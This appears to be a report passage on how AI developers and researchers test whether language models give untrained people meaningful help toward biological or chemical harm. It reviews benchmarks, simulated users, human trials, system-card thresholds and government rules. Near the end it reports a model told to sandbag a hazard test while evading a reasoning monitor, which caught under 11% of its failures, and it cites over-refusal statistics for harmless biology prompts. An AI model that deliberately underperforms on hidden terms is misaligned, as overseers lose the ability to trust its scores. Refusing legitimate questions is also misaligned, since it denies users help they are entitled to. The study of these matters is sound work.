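Few research groups can recruit 600 people for a laboratory trial, so most attempts to make tests more realistic use cheaper designs. This table lists these designs roughly from cheapest to most expensive and shows which of a novice's three tasks each one measures.

| Design | Framing the query | Detecting errors | Acting on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
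| Open-ended versions of expert questions | No | No | No |
| Practical tasks on laboratory records | No, though the model must find some relevant facts itself | No | No |
| Agents that do the work | No, an expert usually sets the task | No | No, the agent acts in the novice's place |
| Simulated novice users | Imitated | Imitated, if the simulated user can reject advice | No |
| Real novices' prompts, replayed on new models | Yes, for messages they have already written | No | No |
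| Human trials on a computer | Partly, depending on how much of the question participants receive | Yes | Only for computer work |
| Human trials in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Open-ended questions

The easiest change is to remove the answer options from an expert's question, as Laurent and colleagues did for much of LAB-Bench's successor. But an expert still chooses the facts and the wording, and the test doesn't require anyone to use the model's answer.

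The problems may also be unrepresentative of laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts usually write such tasks from their sense of what the work involves. The resulting tasks can be scientifically sound and still differ from the problems that come up in a laboratory, where people have to work with the materials, instruments and earlier results they have.

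### Practical tasks on laboratory records

Several tests from 2026 use tasks that are more like everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues that research rarely resembles a single factual question, because researchers have to interpret incomplete evidence, reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists wrote the benchmark's 750 tasks, and that each had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Just over half of the tasks come with files, such as spreadsheets, microscope images or raw instrument output.

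The model receives each task once, may search the web, and gives one final reply. A grader compares the reply with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The average rubric has 25 criteria, and a reply passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points.

GPT-Rosalind, a specialised OpenAI model, did best of the five models tested. It earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 came second, passing 25.7%. On 171 of the 750 tasks, every model failed. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so current scores may well be higher. OpenAI built both the test and three of the five models.

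One published example shows how a reply can be mostly right and still fail. The model has to analyse data from a tumour slide and recommend treatments. The rubric gives 30 points for identifying tissue types, 21 for finding possible drug targets and 25 for the recommendation. A reply that got the first two parts entirely right but recommended nothing would earn 51 of the 76 points, or 67%, and fail. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. A novice could easily miss the gap in such a reply, because most of what it contains is correct.

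The prompt in the same example specifies the method for grouping the data, the number of groups and the statistics to report, so the expert who wrote it had already planned the analysis. Liu and colleagues made some of the prompts ambiguous because people rarely write perfectly precise prompts. But scientists tend to leave out what a colleague would already know, and a novice's prompt may instead lack the detail the answer depends on.

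GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that required a file or a web page. The tasks with files may have been harder in other ways too. Still, the drop matters for a novice who hopes to upload everything and have the model identify the problem, instead of describing it.

#### Tasks from changes that scientists made

Sivakumar and colleagues work at Benchling, which also produced the cloning tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning*. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, they looked for published protocols that scientists had adapted to new experiments. They compared 96 published protocols with the adapted versions and turned the differences into 149 questions. At least two reviewers with doctorates and laboratory experience checked each question.

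The model receives the protocol and a question in a scientist's everyday wording, and can search the web. Another language model then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion in the rubric. If criterion j has weight wⱼ and the reply scores sⱼ on it, the overall score is

Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ 2wⱼ,

which is the share of the weighted points that the reply earned. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2% over ten attempts per question, and the other eight models averaged between 34.1% and 47.1%.

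Models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at judging what an expert would consider the "most likely" explanation or the "best" approach. That weakness in judgment would hurt a novice more than an expert, because an expert given four plausible causes can rank them and start with the most promising, while a novice will probably ask the model which one to try.

This finding comes from an informal reading of the models' failures, not a measured comparison. The marking may also explain part of it, because the rubrics are based on what one scientist did. If that scientist chose an approach because of the equipment available, a model that suggested an equally good alternative could lose points. The reviewers were supposed to check that each question was answerable, but no experts took the test, so it is unclear how often a second scientist would have agreed with the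 first.

But other tests show a similar weakness. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing the next one. *GeneBench-Pro* has 129 problems in which an agent must analyse messy biological data over many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had the best result, at 31.5%. The models often identified a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis that the sign should have ruled out.

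Sivakumar and colleagues also calculated how a model would score if someone always picked the best of its ten replies. Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 59% to about 75%. They treat this as an upper limit, because picking the best reply every time requires the rubric, which a novice would not have.

#### Raw data from routine work

Published figures are usually tidy because their authors chose the clearest ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to cover what such figures leave out, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In its 100 tasks, agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short on some of this work.

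A novice's results are likely to be messier than a published figure, so a high score on raw data is better evidence of usefulness than a high score on polished images. But in a raw-data test, someone has already decided what to measure, run a suitable control and saved the right file. A novice who skipped the control would have no data to upload that could reveal the mistake.

#### A chemistry test with the same limits

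MedChemBench is a similar test for chemistry, with 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents on drug design. According to OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, the model usually receives what the researchers knew at some point in their project, including the compounds they had studied and some of their results. It may then have to predict how related compounds behaved in later experiments. Predictions earn partial credit based on how close they are to the measured values.

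GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules, but only about half for selecting compounds and predicting numerical properties. A reader who saw only the overall 83.3% would probably overestimate how well the model chooses what to make next.

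Someone who knew where to look could easily check for some of the errors in this test. On one problem, the correct molecule had a ring of 18 atoms, but GPT-5.6 Sol drew a ring of 15 in all ten attempts. A novice could count the atoms but would first have to know that the size of the ring mattered.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have seen the published sources during training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test that avoids this problem by using 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. It can't recall the answer from a publication, but the academics had already formulated the hypotheses and designed the experiments.

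### Agents that do the work themselves

An agent can take over some of the steps at which a novice might fail. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biological software. The agents managed the initial steps, which could make such software accessible to people with less expertise. Lee and colleagues recommend separate tests of whether agents can also use the software for design.

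Another RAND study used a simulation of a benchtop synthesis machine's controls to test whether agents could design DNA for the machine. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, summarises the results. Older models consistently overlooked one operation that a few lines of code could have supplied, and the omission would have ruined the product. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including review by experts. In a physical test, one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein worked, and its laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

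These results support the argument that agents make the user's skill irrelevant. If an agent can read the files, choose the software, run the analysis and check the output, even a user who can do none of this would have a success rate close to the agent's own score. The low success rates of novices with chatbots would then apply only to a way of working that people are about to abandon.

The usual reply is that someone must still set the goal, handle the material and judge the result. The earlier invented example, in which novices with a model succeed on about 26% of problems, shows how much the outcome can depend on these remaining tasks. If an agent acts on its own answers, the novice can no longer reject a good one, and the success rate rises to 30%. If the agent also asks for everything the novice left out, it matches the model's 80% accuracy on experts' questions, but the success rate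 rises to only 40% because the novice still carries out just half of the right answers correctly. The rate can reach 80% only if the agent, or a machine it controls, does the bench work without error.

The argument that agents make the user's skill irrelevant is fairly convincing for tasks such as getting a program to run without crashing, where the goal is easy to set and software can largely check the result. It is weaker in a laboratory, where the agent has only the information that someone measures, photographs or reports. The agent cannot detect that a sample spilled unless a camera was pointing at it, and a user who does not know what a good result looks like may accept a bad one.

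The older models in the DNA study left out an operation. A specialist who noticed this could have fixed it in minutes. A novice would have received a design that looked complete, and might have blamed the machine or the chemicals when it failed. Newer models no longer made that mistake, so better agents can remove particular errors that novices would miss, but a novice has no way of knowing which errors remain.

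Newer evaluations give agents longer tasks. Turner quotes a description of one by Sequitur Research. The evaluation measures how much of a simulated wet-lab workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete without help, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. Nobody handles any material in the simulation, so even a perfect score would not show what happens when a novice follows the agent's instructions at a bench.

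An agent's score can also understate what a person could achieve with it. The Virginia commentary notes that RAND's DNA study could not show what people and agents might do together, and even a novice might have noticed something the agent missed. Researchers could measure the user's contribution by having novices and experts give the same agent the same goal in their own words, then comparing the results.

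### Conversations and simulated users

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces medical exam questions with conversations about health. Physicians wrote rubrics for judging the model's reply to the user's last message. A rubric can reward a model for asking about a missing symptom, which an exam question with one right answer cannot. But the conversation stops after the model's reply, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the user would have understood the question or answered it correctly.

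A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the novice in a conversation with the model under test. The researcher gives it a role, such as a person with no laboratory training whose experiment has failed, and the facts of the case. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user produces a decision or the conversation reaches a message limit. The researcher then grades the final decision, the advice or both. Thousands of these conversations cost less than a small human trial, and the researcher can repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

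Simulated users tend to write clearer and more complete messages than real people. The simulator's instructions contain the whole case, so it can copy the relevant facts into its first message. It has also been trained to write orderly text and answer questions. A real novice may ignore some questions, misread others and return later with a different problem.

Simulating ignorance is harder still. A simulator playing a patient with a brain haemorrhage was probably trained on medical texts that list "worst headache ever" as a warning sign, and it may use the phrase even when playing someone who has never heard of it. Instructions to use simple words don't necessarily prevent this, because simple words can still convey exactly the right information.

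Researchers can make the task harder by telling the model that simulates the user to reveal a fact only when the tested model asks for it. The test then measures whether the tested model asks good questions, which is useful, but it assumes that the user knows the answers. In a laboratory, a novice may not know the temperature because nobody recorded it, or may confidently report the wrong one.

For these reasons, researchers need to compare a simulator with real people before relying on it. In the Oxford medical study, conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures of real participants. Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulator on conversations from ChatBench, which raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points. But their users could see a complete exam question, so the simulator learned how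 people shorten or paraphrase a question, not how they describe a problem they don't understand.

Even a well-tested user simulator can become outdated. People write differently to a model that asks questions than to one that gives a long answer at once, so a simulator trained on conversations with an older model may not reproduce how people write to a newer one.

### Replaying real prompts

Researchers can avoid imitating novices by sending newer models the messages that real novices wrote in an earlier study. Experts then judge whether the new replies are better. This directly tests whether a better model can cope with poor framing, because the omissions, misspellings and confused descriptions are real. Every model also receives the same messages, so differences between novices cannot affect the comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues based their optimism about 2026 models partly on such evidence.

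The method works best for the first message in a conversation, because later messages respond to what the old model wrote. Suppose a novice asked why an experiment had failed, the old model suggested contamination, and the novice then asked how to clean the equipment. If the new model correctly identifies the choice of materials as the cause, the saved question about cleaning no longer makes sense.

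Researchers can keep the old model's replies in the conversation and ask the new model only for the next one. This tests whether the new model would correct the old model's mistake, which is harder than avoiding it. They can also have a simulated user write every user message after the first, but those messages then have all the weaknesses of simulation.

Saved prompts also reflect the model people wrote them for. The engineering students at Delft spelled out the robot's route much more often for the weaker model than for the stronger one, so prompts written for an old model may contain more guidance than people would give a new one. Replaying saved prompts gives little information about novices who gave up early or never thought to ask, because they left few prompts or none.

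A replay also cannot show whether novices would have followed the better replies, because someone who had learned to distrust the old model might reject the new one's correct advice.

### Trials with people

Trials in which people use a language model on a computer measure what they do with its replies. These trials better measure how people frame a problem when participants have to describe a written case themselves, as in the Oxford study, than when they receive a finished question, as in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues.

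A trial could use material from the newer benchmarks to test more of how novices frame a problem. For example, novices could receive the files from a LifeSciBench task and a general goal instead of the finished question, and would have to work out what to ask. Researchers could then compare the novices' results with the model's score on the expert's version of the same task. Liu and colleagues propose a similar comparison between benchmark scores and studies of how models perform in working laboratories. The trial would not test laboratory work, but it could cost far less than a laboratory trial and finish within weeks.

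A laboratory trial includes all three of the novice's tasks, which makes it the most realistic design but also the hardest to interpret. Hong and colleagues measured how many people completed the work, but a completion rate does not show whether those who did not finish asked the wrong question, believed a wrong answer or made a mistake at the bench. The later analysis of transcripts and notebooks only partly separated these causes.

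Researchers could estimate how much novices lose at each stage by comparing four groups that all use the same model. The first group would work without further help. In the second, an expert would write the prompts. In the third, the expert would also point out errors in the replies. The fourth would receive a complete and correct plan. With about 75 people per group, as in the 2025 trial, the study would need about 300 participants and would detect only large differences. It would also need easier tasks, because researchers would learn almost nothing from four groups with success rates near 5%.

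Active Site recommends repeating laboratory trials regularly to track changes in both users' skills and the models. A benchmark or a replay can be repeated on every new model, but neither measures whether people have become better at using models. If novices succeed more often in 2027 than in 2025, the cause could be better models or more skilled novices. Researchers could find out by giving some of the 2027 participants the 2025 models, if the companies still make them available.

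## How developers and governments judge help to novices

The 2025 laboratory trial took more than a year of full-time work, far longer than a company usually waits before releasing a finished model. Developers must therefore judge how much a model could help an untrained person before anyone has watched untrained people use it. They publish their reasoning in *system cards*, documents released with a new model that describe its tests and safeguards.

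### The wording of the thresholds

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Each type of danger has its own definition of High. In biology and chemistry, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

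This definition differs from the human trials in who counts as a novice and in its baseline. The English and film graduates in the study by Zhang and colleagues had less training than OpenAI's novice, while many of the biology undergraduates in the laboratory trial probably fit the description. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a new model can count as High even if it helps no more than the previous year's models did. If the baseline moved with each new model, every model could avoid a High rating by being only slightly more helpful than the one before.

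Anthropic's equivalent is CB-1 (CB stands for chemical and biological). Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes CB-1 capabilities as "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons", while CB-2 concerns novel ones. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic assesses the model's help to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons", and considers that help limited, with some uncertainty. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described such people as having a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

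Google DeepMind defines its first threshold by actors' resources instead of their training. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. A trained biologist with little money could fall under this definition but not under the other two. Expected harm also depends on how many people might try and how much damage they could do, neither of which a test of the model can measure.

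None of these definitions specifies how many novices a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This matters because human trials can show whether a model helps a typical novice but cannot rule out that it helps a rare one. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, a trial with 77 people would have less than a 1% chance of including a success. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 participants, all of whom failed.

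### The evidence in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level. OpenAI chose them because it suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Specialists wrote all four, and OpenAI compares the model's scores with those of other specialists.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
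|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multi-select | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, four options | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, written answers | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is the score the experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as their joint answer. Some expert groups were small. The threshold for the unpublished protocols is based on the scores of only 12 people, so one or two strong performers could have moved it by several points.

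GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI treated it as High. The company calls this a precaution and says further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also considers two of the three tests the model passed to be close to *saturated*. A test is saturated when models score so well that their results no longer distinguish them.

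The card cites red-teaming (having people try to draw harmful help out of a model), outside testing and earlier laboratory studies as further evidence. In SecureBio's outside tests, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but did about as well as its predecessor on the pathogen test and worse on World-Class Biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers that model's two successors. OpenAI again rated both High in biology and chemistry, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on the tests for that level had fallen slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability.

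OpenAI simulated novice use more directly when red-teaming GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passage Turner quotes from the card, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards. They wrote short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Because the exercise concerned novel threats, it provides little evidence about the High level, which concerns known ones. The experts could also imitate a novice's prompts more easily than a novice's judgement, since a real novice might not have recognised that the ideas were weak.

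Anthropic has used a wider range of evidence. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers human trials on acquiring a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts, knowledge questions, virology tasks and part of LAB-Bench. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give novices significant help, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft.

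Later that year, the biological evaluations that Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 4.5 included a virology trial and two rounds of red-teaming, one of them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government. The trial was meant to test for the next danger level, and its participants had doctorates and were not novices. Once a company treats the novice threshold as crossed, it has less reason to keep testing novices, so whether they really benefit can stay unresolved indefinitely.

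Anthropic has also changed how it uses thresholds. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information could be useful even to experts. This is indirect evidence about novices, because information that saves an expert a week might be useless to someone who does not know how to apply it.

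Developers judge some newer models mainly by comparing them with older ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save time and are reasonable if the older model's assessment was sound. But they add no new evidence about what people can do with a model, so any mistake about what novices can do with the older model carries over to the newer one.

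Google has published less that outsiders can check. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of Anthropic's card for that model, Mowshowitz complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview of its tests and often left out the results. He makes the same complaint about parts of Anthropic's much longer document. Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a dangerous answer could itself be dangerous, but publishing only a score rarely would be.

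#### Chemistry

OpenAI's High level covers both biological and chemical threats, but the four tests in the table cover only biology. The company prioritizes biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for both fields. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 discusses chemical risks under a separate heading, but all ten evaluations listed in its results are about biology.

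Using biology scores to rate the risk in both biology and chemistry is cautious when the scores are high, because a High rating brings in safeguards for both fields. It would be risky if the scores were low, because a model could be poor at virology and still know a lot of chemistry. Novices may also face different obstacles in the two fields. Keeping cells alive for weeks requires different skills from running a chemical reaction, so even a good trial of novices in a biology laboratory would leave the chemical half of the threshold mostly untested.

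### Why a low score carries more weight than a high one

Developers use expert-written tests mainly to rule out danger, because a model cannot provide knowledge it does not have. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that a novice could use it.

An invented example shows how uneven the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would give novices meaningful help. Of the models that would help, 95% score above the threshold, but so do 60% of those that would not. After a low score, the chance that the model helps novices is

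(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.03,

or 3%. After a high score, it is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.28,

or 28%. The low score nearly settles the matter, while the high score moves the estimate by only eight points. If every new model scored above the threshold, whether or not it helped novices, a high score would leave the estimate at 20%.

A high score can still change what a company does. The company can no longer argue that the model knows too little to be dangerous, so it needs another reason to consider the model safe, such as a human trial or strong safeguards. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a statement about the evidence for safety, and the test does not support reading it as a claim that the model probably helps novices.

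Developers set their thresholds by experts' scores, so a model that falls below a threshold could still help novices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored about 5% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A model that scored 25% would fall short of OpenAI's 31% threshold but would still answer about five times as many questions correctly as those novices did. To show that a model has nothing to teach novices, developers would have to show that it scores close to what novices score without it.

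### When a low score misleads

A model may also be more capable than its score suggests. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out abilities that its testers missed.

Refusals are the clearest example. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on the 60-question tacit knowledge test, or 38 right answers. OpenAI adjusted this to 90%, or 54 right answers, which means it gave credit for about 16 questions the model had refused or only partly answered. The unadjusted score was well below the 80% threshold, mostly because of the model's safety training.

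A second model allows a check on that adjustment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October for approved organisations, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it works) as GPT-6 Astra. It differs mainly in refusing less. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. The 15-point gain therefore came from refusing fewer questions.

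GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on the tacit knowledge test when its remaining refusals were counted as correct. Even this generous figure is below the 90% that the same method gave GPT-6 Astra, so the method probably overstated what GPT-6 Astra knew. Without the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 had 47 right answers, one short of the 48 needed for 80%, so whether it passes depends on how the company counts a handful of refusals.

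Other test conditions, such as access to web search, matter less. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%. GPT-6 Astra had access to web search in the original test, but the models it was compared with did not.

A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a system that read the model's written reasoning flagged less than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. The model underperformed only when instructed, so the experiment shows that false low scores are possible, but not that any published score is false.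 Mowshowitz nevertheless mentions this possibility as a reason for concern about GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower biology scores.

The test with written answers about published protocols may understate models' ability because its marking rejects some good answers, for example when a model names a real problem other than the one the question writer introduced. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, lower than the 43.8% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from February 2026. Yet models have improved a great deal in biology since then, and GPT-6 Astra beat the experts on a harder test of unpublished protocols. If OpenAI had relied on the published-protocol test alone, it could have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below the High level.

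Low scores are weak evidence that a model doesn't help novices if the testers made little effort to get high ones. In the invented example, if refusals and poor prompting made 30% of the helpful models score low instead of 5%, and nothing else changed, a low score would leave a 16% chance that the model helps novices, only slightly below the 20% before the test.

### Trials of written plans

Companies and research institutes cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have had people plan one on paper, and experts then grade the plans. Unlike a knowledge test, these trials require participants to decide what to ask and which answers to believe.

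In January 2024, RAND published one of the first such trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. Four teams had only the internet, four also had one language model, and four had the internet and a different model. The teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and those with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

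The RAND participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so their result is evidence about models with safeguards. OpenAI's trial with biologists and students, published in the same month, used a research version that refused less, but the small gains it found were not statistically significant either.

In 2024, OpenAI used results from tests with people to rule out danger directly. It measured how much GPT-4o, its main model that year, improved experts' and novices' answers to questions about creating a biological threat, and rated the risk low. Two years later, the threshold still referred to novices, but none of the four main tests for GPT-6 Astra involved human users.

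Anthropic's trials in 2025 produced larger differences. In the Claude Sonnet 3.7 trial, novices with the model wrote better plans than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. For Claude Opus 4, the company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available points, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

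These results are part of why Anthropic could not rule out significant help from Opus 4. They are also imprecise, because in a group of ten, one person scoring 90% instead of 30% would raise the average by six points.

A plan can score well and still fail in practice, because graders add up points for each part. A plan with nine sound steps out of ten might earn 90% even if the tenth makes it worthless. If a model raises the average score from 25% to 63%, it may have turned hopeless plans into nearly workable ones, or it may have added correct detail to plans that all share one fatal error.

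Grading a written plan also doesn't test whether its author could obtain the materials, keep a sample alive or find out why a result looks wrong. In the laboratory trial, some people with a workable plan still failed to carry it out, so a good plan may lead graders to overestimate what a novice could do. A poor plan may lead them to underestimate it, because a persistent novice could correct mistakes by trying again.

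Anthropic's more recent trials, in which trained biologists planned with and without a model, have the same limits and provide no direct evidence about novices. The card for Mythos Preview describes one such trial with 33 participants. Planning trials remain the best evidence from human participants that most companies can collect before a release, because they take days and cannot lead to an accident. But they resemble an exam more than laboratory work, and their results need the same caution as other test scores.

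### The case for acting early

OpenAI began preparing for the High level before any of its models had reached it. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI acknowledged that people still need access to laboratories and sensitive materials, but argued that these barriers "are not absolute".

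A month later OpenAI applied the High safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. It gave the same reason for GPT-6 Astra more than a year later.

The reasoning depends on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. If a company restricts a harmless model, some researchers lose useful answers until it relaxes the rules. If it releases a dangerous one without restrictions, people could die, and a later correction would not undo that. Let p be the probability that the model would give meaningful help, L the harm that could follow, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards to legitimate users. Restriction is worthwhile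 if

p × r × L > C.

With invented values of p = 2%, r = 50%, L = 10,000 and C = 50, the expected benefit of restricting the model is p × r × L = 100. This exceeds the cost of 50, so the company should restrict the model even though it is 98% likely to be harmless. If safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, the benefit would be 40, which is less than the cost.

Critics can also attack the argument by disputing the formula's values. Neither L nor p comes from measurement, and anyone who assumes a large enough L can justify restricting almost anything. The value of r is disputable too. Models that anyone can download already outscore experts on several biology tests, so a person whom one company turns away may get similar help elsewhere. The benefit of restricting a model therefore depends on how much better it is than the unrestricted ones.

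Models also refuse some legitimate requests, so a student who asks a sensible question about viruses may be turned away. SecureBio measures these refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts ranging from harmless biology to topics that it thinks no public model should help with. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when the figure rose to 57%. Some of these prompts are close to the boundary of what is safe, so the model presumably answers a larger share of everyday biology questions.

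The share of harmless questions that safeguards block varies a great deal between models. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A model with safeguards can still answer most harmless questions, but a developer that aims for this may let more dangerous ones through.

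Companies try to reduce the burden of safeguards by giving trusted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. The one for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a similar system of trust-based access. Infobae explains that an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and controls over who can use the model, and that qualified people must review the output before it informs experiments or major decisions.

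This arrangement helps established laboratories most. A self-taught researcher or a student at a school without an agreement has no organisation to vouch for them, although novices like these might gain the most from a capable model. A professional background also doesn't guarantee good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Thresholds that focus on novices could draw attention away from scientists like these, who need less help.

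Precaution is easiest to defend as a temporary measure. A company that restricts a model because it lacks evidence has a duty to look for that evidence, and OpenAI says that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. The 2025 trial cannot settle the matter for today's models because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, they no longer make some of the mistakes made by the models in the trial. Unless someone runs trials of newer models, a company can keep a restriction for years without learning whether it was needed.

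### How governments read the evidence

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and runs studies with people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that models have surpassed specialists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that models with tools such as web search can increasingly design feasible pieces of DNA and protocols. It also reports that novices succeeded in the laboratory, but without a comparison group.

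The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious about predicting real-world effects from test results. It says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. A model may be less useful in practice than its scores suggest, or cause harm that no test predicted.

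California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers the risk that a model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and does not mention the training of the person receiving the help. Expert-written tests are closer to this wording than to OpenAI's, because they compare the quality of a model's answers with that of experts' answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which requires evidence about what people could do without the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under both sets of rules, includes these weapons among the risks it must manage.

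Governments could also pay for the missing trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A trial like the one in 2025 would use only a small part of that budget. A public body could also run it on several companies' models at once. A single company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show that its rivals' models are safer or more useful.
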